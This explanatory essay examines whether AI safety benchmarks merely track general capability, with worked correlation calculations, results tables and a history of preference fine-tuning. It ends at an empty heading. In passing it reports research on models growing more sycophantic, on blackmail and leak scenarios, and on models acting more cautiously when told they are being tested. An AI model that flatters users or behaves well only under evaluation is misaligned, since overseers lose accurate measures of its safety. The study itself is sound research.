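A mistake in the fifth step can reverse the finding. MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark that measures how often a model seeks power or causes harm while playing text adventure games. The conference version reports a correlation of 0.46 between its power-seeking measure and capability, and interprets this as power-seeking decreasing as models become more capable. The longer version reports −46.1%, which would mean that power-seeking increases. Both versions describe higher scores as safer. The sets of models overlap heavily and the two values are almost the same size, so one version has probably mistakenly reversed the scale. Anyone who quotes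 such a correlation should check which end of the scale is safe.

### A rank correlation by hand

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. It runs from 1, when the rankings are identical, to −1, when one is the exact reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means that knowing a model's place in one ranking says little about its place in the other. Suppose that five invented models have the following ranks, where 1 is the lowest score and 5 the highest:

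| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | Difference *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. When there are no ties, the formula for *n* models is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

which here gives

ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

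Ren and colleagues would write this as 80%, which is easy to misread as the share of the variation in safety ranks that capability explains. That share is the square of the correlation, 0.8² = 0.64. So about a third of the variation is unexplained even in this example, where only neighbouring models have swapped places.

Reversing the safety scale reverses the sign of the correlation. If the safety score counted successful attacks instead of failed ones, the safety ranks would be 4, 5, 3, 1, 2. The squared differences would add up to 36, and the correlation would be −0.8.

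Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares benchmarks using ranks instead of raw scores because scores tend to rise more slowly near the top of a benchmark, so the relation between two benchmarks is rarely a straight line. But ranks hide the size of the differences. The correlation for the five models would still be 0.8 if their safety scores were all between 50.0 and 50.4, even though a more capable model would not be meaningfully safer. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope, which is how much the safety score rises as capability rises. A company can use a benchmark to present capability gains as large safety gains only if both the correlation and the slope are high.

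### The parallel check against training compute

A sceptic could object that the capability score depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ren and colleagues therefore repeated the last step with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer used to train the model, in place of the capability score. Where they had no published figure, they used a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

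A token is a word or a piece of one. By this formula, a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens took about 8.4 × 10²² operations to train. Ren and colleagues could get this figure for 21 of the 26 chat models.

Compute is a useful second measure because it involves no test questions. If a safety score rises with compute, a developer could probably raise it by spending more on training, however one defines "capability". But compute isn't much of an independent check. Its correlation with the capability score was 96.5% among the base models, so the two measures were bound to give similar results for most benchmarks.

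### The models, the benchmarks and the reference points

The main analysis used only models with openly available weights, because some of the tests need internal probabilities that companies with closed models don't provide. The models came from eight families, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and DeepSeek. Ren and colleagues analysed chat models and base models separately, and report the chat results by default.

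The capability score came from twelve benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad exam in academic and professional subjects, and tests of school arithmetic, competition mathematics, medicine, logic and everyday physical reasoning. One component explained 70.8% of the variance across all twelve among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. A single scale from weak to strong therefore accounts for most of the differences between these models.

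To judge whether a safety correlation is high, one needs something to compare it with. Ren and colleagues offer three reference points:

- The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance tests that are meant to measure much the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5%.
- The capability benchmarks had a mean correlation of 67.5% with one another among the chat models.
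- A correlation below 40% counts as low.

The 67.5% mean correlation and the 70.8% of variance captured by the principal component are nearly the same finding, so they don't count as two separate pieces of evidence that general capability exists. If twelve benchmarks have a mean correlation of 0.675 with one another, a plain average captures (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12 of the variance, or about 70%. The principal component can capture only slightly more.

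The 67.5% average is also a rather lenient standard, because it compares single benchmarks with each other, whereas a capabilities correlation compares a safety benchmark with a combination of twelve. Combining tests averages out some of their quirks, so correlations with the combination tend to be higher. The twelve capability benchmarks had a mean correlation of about 83% with the combined score, ranging from 61.5% for competition mathematics to 89.7% for medical questions. That comparison is a little too strict, because each benchmark is part of the score it is compared with. A fair threshold for saying that a safety benchmark behaves like a capability benchmark is probably between the two averages.

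The 40% cutoff is a convention, but a reasonable one for this number of models. With 26 unrelated models, chance would produce a correlation above 39% or below −39% about one time in twenty. Many of these models are closely related, so the real uncertainty is larger. The difference between correlations of 20% and 35%, for instance, is too small to support much of a conclusion.

### The results by area

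The table gives the main results for chat models. In every row, a positive number means that more capable models got safer scores.

| Area | Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | Good answers in 80 conversations, marked by a language model | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another anonymous model | 62.1% | 61.5% |
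| Instruction-following | IFEval | Obeying checkable instructions, such as a word limit | 57.8% | Not reported |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Choosing the truth over a common misconception | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Robustness to tricky text | ANLI | Judging inferences that people wrote to fool older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
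| Robustness to jailbreaks | HarmBench, with three kinds of attack | Not producing harmful content under attack | −28.4% to −42.8% | −9.2% to −22.5% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring sentences that contain stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Sycophancy | Model-written questions | Not repeating the answer the user seems to want | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP (three subjects) | Getting questions about weapons and cyberattacks wrong | −81.1% to −87.5% | −83.0% to −91.1% |

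The results on human preferences matter most for the dispute over RLHF. Ren and colleagues conclude that human-preference benchmarks largely measure capability and give developers much the same goal as any other capability benchmark. This seems right for MT-Bench, but the case is weaker for Chatbot Arena. Its 62.1% correlation with capability is slightly below the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. Squaring it gives 39%, so most of the variation in users' preferences comes from something else, which could be tone, formatting, willingness to answer, or noise in the votes.

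GPQA is a science exam, but its creators hoped that questions too hard for non-experts would also be useful in experiments on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check. Ren and colleagues included GPQA in the capability score in the conference version of their paper. In the longer version, they moved it to the safety benchmarks and found, unsurprisingly, that it correlates highly with capability. That correlation is a fair reason to criticize anyone who reports a GPQA score as progress on oversight, but it isn't evidence about experiments that use GPQA questions to test whether a weak judge can get true answers from a stronger model.

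In machine ethics, the research area that tries to make AI systems behave morally, more capable models did better on tests of ordinary morality but were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure capability while tests of behaviour may not, but they warn readers never to rely on such a distinction without measuring. The warning is a bit severe. The distinction is a good first guess about a new benchmark, because a multiple-choice question about right and wrong still tests knowledge.

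In other areas, the correlation with capability varies by benchmark or metric. The two robustness rows have opposite signs. Whether calibration correlates with capability depends on the formula used to measure it. One half of BBQ, a bias benchmark, has a high correlation with capability, and the other half does not. An overview that labels a whole area "safety" or "capability" will often be wrong about some of that area's benchmarks.

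### What a high, a low and a negative value mean

A high correlation means that the benchmark ranks models in roughly the same order as a test of general capability would. The property it measures will probably improve as models improve, even if nobody works on it. The conference version says that a strong correlation is still a good outcome when the benchmark captures something that matters for safety, since ordinary progress may then largely solve the problem. Its argument is about where the limited number of researchers should spend their time.

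A high correlation can also come from a poor test of a real problem. People who work on alignment often worry about rare cases in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal, as the game-playing agent did when it ignored the coin. Ren and colleagues reply that if such cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. That is fair, but a flaw in the benchmarks doesn't show that the worry is mistaken or that research on it is really capability research.

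A safety benchmark may also correlate highly with capability because safety research tied the property it measures to capability, which complicates the case against RLHF. CyberSecEval 2 is a set of tests of how models handle requests related to cyberattacks. On the part that measures whether models refuse to help with an attack, the correlation with capability was −19.6% for base models and 40.4% for chat models. The more capable base models were, if anything, slightly less safe, but after chat training the more capable models were safer. The conference version also credits RLHF with making reductions in toxic language go along with model scale, which earlier training methods had struggled to do. A benchmark could therefore have a high correlation today because of good safety work done a few years ago. The correlation alone doesn't show whether this happened or the property was never separate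 from capability.

A low correlation means that general capability doesn't predict the score well. A benchmark needs this to measure something distinct, but it doesn't show that the benchmark is good. A test that gave each model a random score would also have a correlation of about zero. Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation can also come from having too little data to detect small changes, or from a dataset that measures something other than what its name suggests. *MoralChoice*, a benchmark about moral decisions, illustrates another cause. Most models scored about 100% on it, which left hardly any difference for capability, or anything else, to explain. Its correlation was 46.7% for chat models and 25.8% for base models, but neither number is strong evidence about whether morality and capability go together. Low agreement is also common among safety benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks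 Actually Measure* (2026) found that even those with the same label often rank models differently, which may only mean that the label covers several things.

A negative correlation means that more capable models score as less safe. The sycophancy result is the clearest warning of this kind because the test's design doesn't force it. A model could in principle become both more knowledgeable and more willing to disagree with its user, but in 2024 more capable models tended to be less willing to disagree.

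The strong negative values for WMDP need a different reading because they follow almost automatically from how the benchmark is scored. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Ren and colleagues reversed the scores, so a model does well by not knowing the answers. Models that know more biology in general also know more dangerous biology, so they score lower. The benchmark is useful for measuring methods that remove particular knowledge from a model and leave the rest alone. Such a method would raise a model's WMDP score without lowering its general capability scores, whereas making the model larger would not have this effect.

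The negative correlations for jailbreaks are weak among chat models but were much stronger among base models, from −61.5% to −79.2%. Part of the reason may be that a very weak model can't write a usable answer to a harmful request even when it complies, so it is scored as safe because it lacks ability. Chat training seems to have removed much of the link between capability and harmful answers, but it has not yet produced models that become safer as they become more capable.

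### What Ren and colleagues concluded and recommended

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate strongly with general capability and training compute. They place benchmarks for alignment, scalable oversight, truthfulness and robustness on fixed test sets in this half. Bias, robustness to attacks that adapt to the model, and most calibration measures correlate relatively weakly with capability, and sycophancy and hazardous knowledge have clearly negative correlations with it.

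"Around half" describes only the benchmarks they chose. They picked well-known ones, with several from some areas and only one or two from others, and moving GPQA from one side to the other changes the count. They also left out interpretability, anomaly detection and the detection of hidden malicious behaviour planted in a model, because these areas had no established benchmarks. The result therefore doesn't support the claim that half of AI safety research is really capability research. It does support the more modest claim that a reader who knows only that a new model has improved on a popular safety benchmark has learned rather little about safety.

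The longer version makes three recommendations:

1. Anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation.
2. Benchmark designers should look for safety properties that don't correlate with capability, because a benchmark of that kind rewards differential safety progress.
3. Developers should claim better safety only when they have made differential progress, and should stop presenting scores on highly correlated benchmarks as safety results. They should also recheck old benchmarks as training methods change.

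The first recommendation takes little extra work and is hard to object to. A team that builds a benchmark will normally run it on a range of models anyway, and published capability scores exist for most of those models.

The easiest way to make a benchmark that correlates weakly with general capability is to make a noisy one, so a designer who aims for a low correlation may end up with a worse test. A low correlation should count in a benchmark's favour only if there is separate evidence that the benchmark measures the safety property it is named after.

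The third recommendation would require more than most developers now provide. One compromise would be to allow benchmarks that correlate with capability but require researchers to compare methods on the same underlying model, so that capability can't explain the difference. Ren and colleagues doubt that such a custom would last, and would rather build the control into the benchmark. They point to early research on how image classifiers cope with blurred or damaged pictures, which used measures that controlled for general accuracy. Later papers gradually stopped using them. Building in the control is sensible for a public leaderboard, where developers compete with whole models, but for an individual paper a comparison on one model is still more direct evidence. A method can make real differential progress even on a benchmark with a correlation of 80%. The correlation is measured across many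 models, so it can't show whether a given project was safety research.

The conference version advises researchers to pick safety benchmarks that have a low correlation with capability and then develop methods that increase the correlation. This is compatible with the second recommendation if the correlation is seen as changing over time. A problem that capability doesn't solve is worth working on, and the best solution automatically makes every later, more capable model safer, so that researchers can move on. By this standard, preference fine-tuning may have been excellent safety research in 2022 and a poor use of a safety researcher's time a few years later.

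### A snapshot from 2024

The correlations describe a particular group of models, which are now old and were some way behind the best even in 2024. When Ren and colleagues added OpenAI's GPT-4o, they found a clear gap between it and every open model. GPT-4o also scored 100% on one of the capability benchmarks and about 96% on another. Benchmarks on which a 2024 model scored close to the maximum can't rank the models of 2026, so a new calculation would need harder ones.

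The answer also depends on which capability benchmarks are used. The conference version recalculates the correlations with separate scores for mathematics, knowledge and common sense. AdvGLUE, a robustness benchmark that adds typing errors and misleading phrases to ordinary language questions, has a correlation of 37.0% with mathematics and 70.8% with knowledge. By the 40% rule, it is distinct from mathematics but not from knowledge. TruthfulQA is above 40% for both, at 61.1% and 86.0%.

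"General capability" may also have become less unified. Krakauer split models by release date and found that one component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks in the year to March 2024, but only 64% after models trained to reason at length began to appear that September. The later group has just four models, so the drop is suggestive at best. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a larger and newer set of benchmarks and found that the first component explained about half the variance. A smaller second component favoured models that were good at acting on a computer but weaker at vision and mathematics, which at the time were mostly Anthropic's Claude models. However, Epoch AI also finds a typical rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of capability benchmarks, slightly higher than the 2024 figure of 67.5%, though its models span a wider range of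 release dates, which tends to raise the correlation.

The method is still usable after these later results, because there is still a dominant component to correlate with, but the individual values are less dependable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that these correlations can change a good deal with the scoring formula and the set of models. A benchmark's 2024 number is therefore a reason to check whether it tracks capability today, by recomputing the correlation with current models.

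## How far a capability correlation can be trusted

Even with current models, a recalculated correlation would rest on a few dozen models at most, and so few give a wide margin of error. Fisher's approximation, a standard statistical formula, shows how wide. It converts a correlation *r* into

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

because *z* varies from sample to sample in roughly the shape of a bell curve, with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models and called anything below 40% a low correlation. For *r* = 0.40 and *n* = 26:

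- *z* = 0.4236
- standard error = 1/√23 = 0.2085
- 95% interval for *z* = 0.4236 ± 1.96 × 0.2085, or 0.015 to 0.832

Converted back into correlations, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.68. A benchmark that comes out exactly at the cutoff could be almost unrelated to capability, or about as closely related to it as capability benchmarks typically are to one another. (For rank correlations the interval is slightly wider still.)

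Correlations far from the 40% cutoff are safer to use. For MT-Bench, at 78.7%, the same calculation gives a range of 57% to 90%, which is entirely above the cutoff. For Chatbot Arena, at 62.1%, it gives 31% to 81% if all 26 models had an Arena score, and a wider range if fewer did. So MT-Bench clearly tracks capability, while Chatbot Arena, the other human-preference benchmark, only probably does. Estimating a correlation near 40% to within 10 percentage points would take about 275 models.

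These intervals also assume that the models are independent, but many of the 26 are closely related. If they carried only as much information as 12 independent models (the 12 is a guess), the interval around 0.40 would run from −0.23 to 0.79.

Wang and colleagues found a correlation between two safety benchmarks for AI agents that disappeared when they included more models. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether each was unsafe. In AgentHarm, the model itself is given harmful tasks to carry out. Across seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records as harmless tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. An obvious explanation would be that models that refuse harmful tasks also tend to judge harmless records unsafe, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When the team drew random sets of seven from those 18,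 a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Eighteen models were too few to settle the matter, because the result ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer was left out. The correlation between the same R-Judge measure and MMLU, a measure of capability, was just as unstable. It was 0.85 for the first nine models and 0.16 for 20.

A capabilities correlation from seven or nine models is therefore close to worthless, however striking it looks. Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to be published with one, but this is worth doing only if the number of models and a confidence interval are given too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that they typically give single figures without a confidence interval.

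### Scoring rules and labels

More models would not cure every problem. In R-Judge, the correlation with capability depends on how one adds up the answers. Wang and colleagues compared three scoring rules on the same answers from the same 20 models:

| Scoring rule | What it rewards | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| F1, the benchmark's headline score | Catching unsafe records without too many false alarms | 0.76 |
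| Balanced accuracy | Being right about unsafe and harmless records, counted equally | 0.71 |
| Specificity | Recognising harmless records as harmless | 0.16 |

By the 40% rule, R-Judge is a capability test under two of these and something separate under the third. The reason is fairly plain. Spotting a danger in a long record takes comprehension, while leaving harmless records alone does not: a model that always answered "safe" would have perfect specificity. F1 has the opposite weakness. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

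F1 = 2*π* / (1 + *π*)

In R-Judge, the share of unsafe records (*π*) is 0.527, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable answers scored lower, although all of them could tell unsafe records from harmless ones to some degree. A correlation between capability and a score like this is hard to interpret, whatever its size.

AgentHarm scores a model as safe on a harmful task if it attempts the task and fails. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, looked the safest of the 18 models on this benchmark. It also had the worst specificity on R-Judge, where it recognised 4% of harmless records as harmless. Some of its safety on AgentHarm may be incompetence, which would lower the benchmark's correlation with capability.

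Wang and colleagues looked at four benchmarks, whereas Desai and colleagues, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They used a method from the social sciences to test construct validity, which is whether a test measures the concept it is said to measure. Two tests of the same concept should rank models similarly, and more similarly than tests of different concepts do. They labeled each benchmark with a concept, such as refusal, bias or ethics, and excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or whose results depended too much on answer format.

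Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. Many pairs among those labelled refusal, bias or safety detection had near-zero or negative correlations. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others that shared their label. This is good support for Ren and colleagues because it comes from a different team that used more models and benchmarks, and the pattern held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

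Results from Desai and colleagues also raise a doubt about the 2024 correlations. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they estimated how well a shared concept and a shared answer format each predict that two benchmarks will rank models alike. The formats were multiple choice, written answers checked against a fixed solution, and written answers marked by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they grouped the formats into just two categories, marked by a language model or not, concept no longer predicted agreement. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written replies.

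All twelve benchmarks in the 2024 capability score have fixed right answers. So do ETHICS, GPQA, ANLI and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which all had correlations of about 80% with that score. HarmBench, in which models write replies that another system judges, did not correlate as highly. Format could explain some of this gap. It can't explain all of it, because MT-Bench also uses a language model as judge and correlates about as highly as the fixed-answer benchmarks. The published correlations don't show how much of the gap would remain after accounting for format.

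Weak agreement between benchmarks that share a label doesn't prove that any of them is bad, since the label may cover several things. Comparing rankings can also support a benchmark. OR-Bench tests over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful. Its rankings matched those of other over-refusal benchmarks far better than those of any group of capability benchmarks in the comparison.

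### Is there one thing called safety?

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, worked from single questions instead of whole scores. Item response theory is a set of statistical methods from human testing. In the version they used, the probability that a model answers a question safely is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's level on whatever the benchmark measures, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates models above that difficulty from models below it. For a question with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, a model at *θ* = 1 gives a safe answer 73% of the time and a model at *θ* = −1 only 27% of the time.

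The team fitted this formula to eight safety benchmarks, using answers from up to 192 models. They then examined how the values of *θ* for the eight benchmarks varied together in the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. (The single component behind the 2024 capability score explained 70.8%, though by a somewhat different method.) They kept three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

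Refusal strictness and truthfulness had almost no correlation (0.01). Among the tests of refusal strictness, models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, tended to do badly on the hard version of OR-Bench, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model can therefore raise its average safety score by refusing more of everything. A single capabilities correlation for "safety" is also unreliable, because it would depend on how many benchmarks of each kind went into the average.

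The factors' names are open to some doubt because the three factors line up exactly with three ways of scoring. This is what one would expect if the format effect that Desai and colleagues found were also present here. Language models score all four benchmarks in the refusal group, while the two in the contextual-harm group are scored by looking for matching text in the reply. The truthfulness pair use other kinds of trained scorer, and one of them, Do-Not-Answer, is a test of refusing harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their names summarise a statistical pattern and that they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three. The finding that there is more than one factor seems secure.

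Their work partly eases the shortage of models. About ten questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate its score on several of the benchmarks, at 1–3% of the usual cost. This makes it affordable to test hundreds of models. With 134 independent models, the interval around a correlation of 0.40 would narrow to between 0.25 and 0.53.

A precise correlation would still be a correlation with a test score, which is some distance from harm. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly or only on the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting failures by how often people really make each kind of request:

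expected failures per request = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 80.6% of those about violence and extremism. In a large collection of real conversations, these categories made up 0.05% and 0.79% of requests. Multiplying each category's failure rate by its share of requests gives about 11 failures per million requests for self-harm and about 1,500 for violence. (Yu and colleagues print a higher figure for violence, which doesn't follow from their own inputs.) The expected failures differ by a factor of about 140, even though the refusal rates look fairly similar. If greater capability improved refusals for self-harm but not for violence, a benchmark that counted the two equally would correlate fairly well with capability while users saw hardly any improvement.

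### Across models and within one model

Most papers on safety methods report what happens to one model when researchers change it. A correlation across different models can be a poor predictor of the effect of such a change.

Suppose five models take a capability test and a safety test, each scored out of 100. Researchers then apply a safety method to each model and repeat both tests. The capability scores stay the same.

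| Model | Capability | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 42 | 54 |
| Q | 40 | 40 | 52 |
| R | 50 | 51 | 62 |
| S | 60 | 58 | 70 |
| T | 70 | 66 | 79 |

Before the method is applied, only P and Q are out of order, so the rank correlation is 0.9. The method makes every model safer, by 12 points on average, with no gain in capability. The order doesn't change, so the correlation is still 0.9. Someone who saw only the correlation would have dismissed the benchmark as a capability test, and dismissed the method too.

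Among these models, one extra point of capability goes with about 0.66 extra points of safety, so a developer who relied on capability alone would need about 18 more points of it to match the method's 12-point safety gain. This slope also helps when a method changes both scores. If the method had also raised capability by 5 points, we would expect 5 × 0.66 = 3.3 points of safety from that alone, leaving about 8.7 points of differential safety progress. This estimate is rough because the slope comes from comparing different models, whose makers may have differed in much besides capability.

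The Brier score, a measure of whether a model's stated confidence is justified, is a real benchmark metric of this kind. Lower is better. Across chat models it had a correlation of 95.5% with plain accuracy, so Ren and colleagues call it highly misleading for comparing models. For a model that states the same confidence in every answer, one can write a simple form of the score as

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

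A model that is right 80% of the time but claims to be 95% sure has a Brier score of 0.0225 + 0.16 = 0.1825, where lower is better and the first term measures miscalibration. If researchers teach it to claim 80%, its score improves to 0.16 without any change in its answers. On a fixed model, then, the change in score reflects only the improvement in calibration. But a second model that is right 90% of the time and always claims to be certain scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which is better than the perfectly calibrated model's score. Ren and colleagues accept that the score may isolate calibration on a single model.

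The opposite mistake is to treat a correlation across many companies' models as a forecast for one company's next model. Wang and colleagues checked this for six developers with at least four models each. They measured whether a model avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and whether it resisted three well-known jailbreaks. Within a developer's own models, capability had an average correlation of −0.14 with avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.26 with resisting jailbreaks, and the sign varied from one developer to the next. After adjustment for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the differences between models on blackmail and leaks, and over half on jailbreaks. With so few models per company, this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that how a company trains a model matters more for safety than how capable the model is.

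Other evidence from within model families is mixed. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about applying human rights to real life, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Two similar steps up from Gemini 3 Flash added about 0.6 to capability and almost nothing to safety. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese conversations, larger models were safer in all five model series compared.

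The two results may not conflict. Models of different sizes in one series have usually had similar safety training, so the Japanese comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of size. The Japanese study suggests that larger models may absorb safety training better. There are only three Claude and Gemini comparisons, and they mix changes of size and version. In the Japanese study, models specialised for medicine were both less safe and less helpful than general models of similar size, possibly because the extra training had weakened the effects of earlier safety training. If so, safety and capability would be correlated across such models because a training mistake had damaged both.

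### Should researchers leave what scale will solve?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that computing power keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually overtake clever methods built for the computers of the day. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post that accompanied the benchmark study, applies this lesson to safety. It argues that companies will make their models more capable anyway, so safety researchers should leave properties that improve with capability to others and work on those that stay flat or get worse. The post says this is more urgent if AI begins to automate AI research, because there may then be only a small budget of computing power for safety, which would be wasted on making models smarter.

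There are good reasons to accept this as advice about where one more researcher should go, and they are strongest for human-preference scores. Among base models, the correlation with capability was 64.2% for MT-Bench and 69.7% for TruthfulQA. Some of the best base models also beat many chat models on MT-Bench. Most of the link with capability on these two benchmarks existed before preference fine-tuning, so it's reasonable to expect that it would persist if safety researchers worked on something else.

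For other properties, the link with capability may come from earlier safety work, as it seems to for refusals to help with cyberattacks. In a comment under the post, shash42 pointed out that more capable models also tend to be newer, and so have probably had more safety research put into them. The commenter added that choosing more models with safety training could artificially lower a benchmark's correlation. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations don't show a causal link and may not persist, and thought the method made most sense for models trained in the same way, or even from the same family. But the published correlations pool 26 chat models from eight families, and about three models per family is far too few to calculate a reliable correlation within one.

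Scale and safety work can depend on each other in making models robust to attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models were not reliably more robust unless they had safety training.

Adversarial training also worked better on larger models. If companies apply it widely, robustness will start to rise with capability, and someone who looks only at the correlation will conclude that scale solved the problem, even though scale would not have reliably improved robustness without the training. In the same experiments, attackers gained an advantage when both sides doubled their computing power, though the trend suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage with larger models.

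A problem that scale will solve in five years can still do damage until then. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, the safety researcher Adam Gleave thinks it is far from obvious whether the first models capable of serious, large-scale harm will still be vulnerable to today's fairly simple jailbreaks. More compute and data have solved problems that had resisted a decade of research, but about 10,000 papers on adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) have not produced a solution. Harm can also grow while failure rates fall. If a model's failure rate halves while its use triples, failures rise by 50%.

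Trends can also reverse. TruthfulQA scores seemed to get worse with scale in 2021 but clearly improved with it by 2024, and adamk and colleagues expect that sycophancy may follow the same pattern. A trend could also reverse for the worse. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.44 between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks in their first 21 models, and +0.07 in 19 others, though the difference could be due to chance.

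More worryingly, capable models may learn to behave well in tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Applying this instruction to the whole test raised the estimated *θ* by a median of 1.69. For a question with *a* = 1 that a model had answered safely half the time, this would raise the rate of safe answers to 84%. If more capable models did this without being told, safety scores would rise with capability even though the models were no safer in use.

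Benchmarks also mostly cover known dangers. Yu and colleagues classed 170 of their 210 benchmarks as tests of known, well-understood risks and only two as able to reveal wholly unforeseen ones. A problem that first appears in a much larger model has no benchmark yet, so no one can measure its correlation with capabilities. Ren and colleagues want researchers to anticipate such problems, but their test can't identify them.

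A smaller dispute in the comments concerns the slope, which Ren and colleagues consider alongside the correlation. The commenter nostalgebraist objected that the two overlap, because

slope = correlation × (spread of safety scores / spread of capability scores)

Once the correlation is known, the slope adds only information about how widely the safety scores vary. adamk agreed that this was the more natural way to put it. If models of very different capability all score about the same, a targeted safety method will usually stand out, even when the correlation is high. Anyone who reports a capabilities correlation should therefore report the spread of the safety scores too.

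The advice to leave a problem to capability researchers also assumes that they will work on it. They will surely work on improving preference scores, because users choose assistants they like. Resistance to jailbreaks sells fewer subscriptions, and a company may stop working on it once the attacks that make the news no longer succeed.

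## Classifying preference fine-tuning and instruction-following

Researchers first trained AI systems on human judgements because of a safety problem, though companies now work on preference scores without encouragement. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of using reinforcement learning (RL) to train a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula will often produce a robot that scores well without doing what anyone wanted. They linked this problem to concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems".

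Their method instead looks for a reward that predicts which of two clips people will prefer. If *R*_A and *R*_B are the total predicted rewards for clips A and B,

P(a person prefers A) = e^(*R*_A) / (e^(*R*_A) + e^(*R*_B))

When A's total is 2 points higher, the formula gives an 88% chance that a person will prefer A. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward for a backflip by hand.

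InstructGPT's reward model applies the same formula to whole answers instead of clips. The formula only predicts which of two things a person will pick, and nothing in it refers to harm, honesty or human values. Its effect on safety therefore depends on what the developer asks people to reward, so the label "RLHF" alone is little help in deciding whether a paper counts as safety research.

### What InstructGPT changed

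Ouyang and colleagues turned the method into a way of making products. They trained mostly on prompts from OpenAI's customers, and they argued partly that the method needed little computing. The reinforcement-learning stage for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3's original training. Raters preferred that model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model, which is also a commercial reason to do the work.

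The safety results were weaker. Raters liked the smallest InstructGPT model, but it was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request it was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for toxic text it was much more toxic. InstructGPT also showed no improvement over GPT-3 on bias.

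These figures are what one would expect from a model that had mainly learned to follow instructions. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The figures are too old to describe today's models, but they show that a model can get much better at following instructions without getting much safer.

### Did RLHF research do more harm than good?

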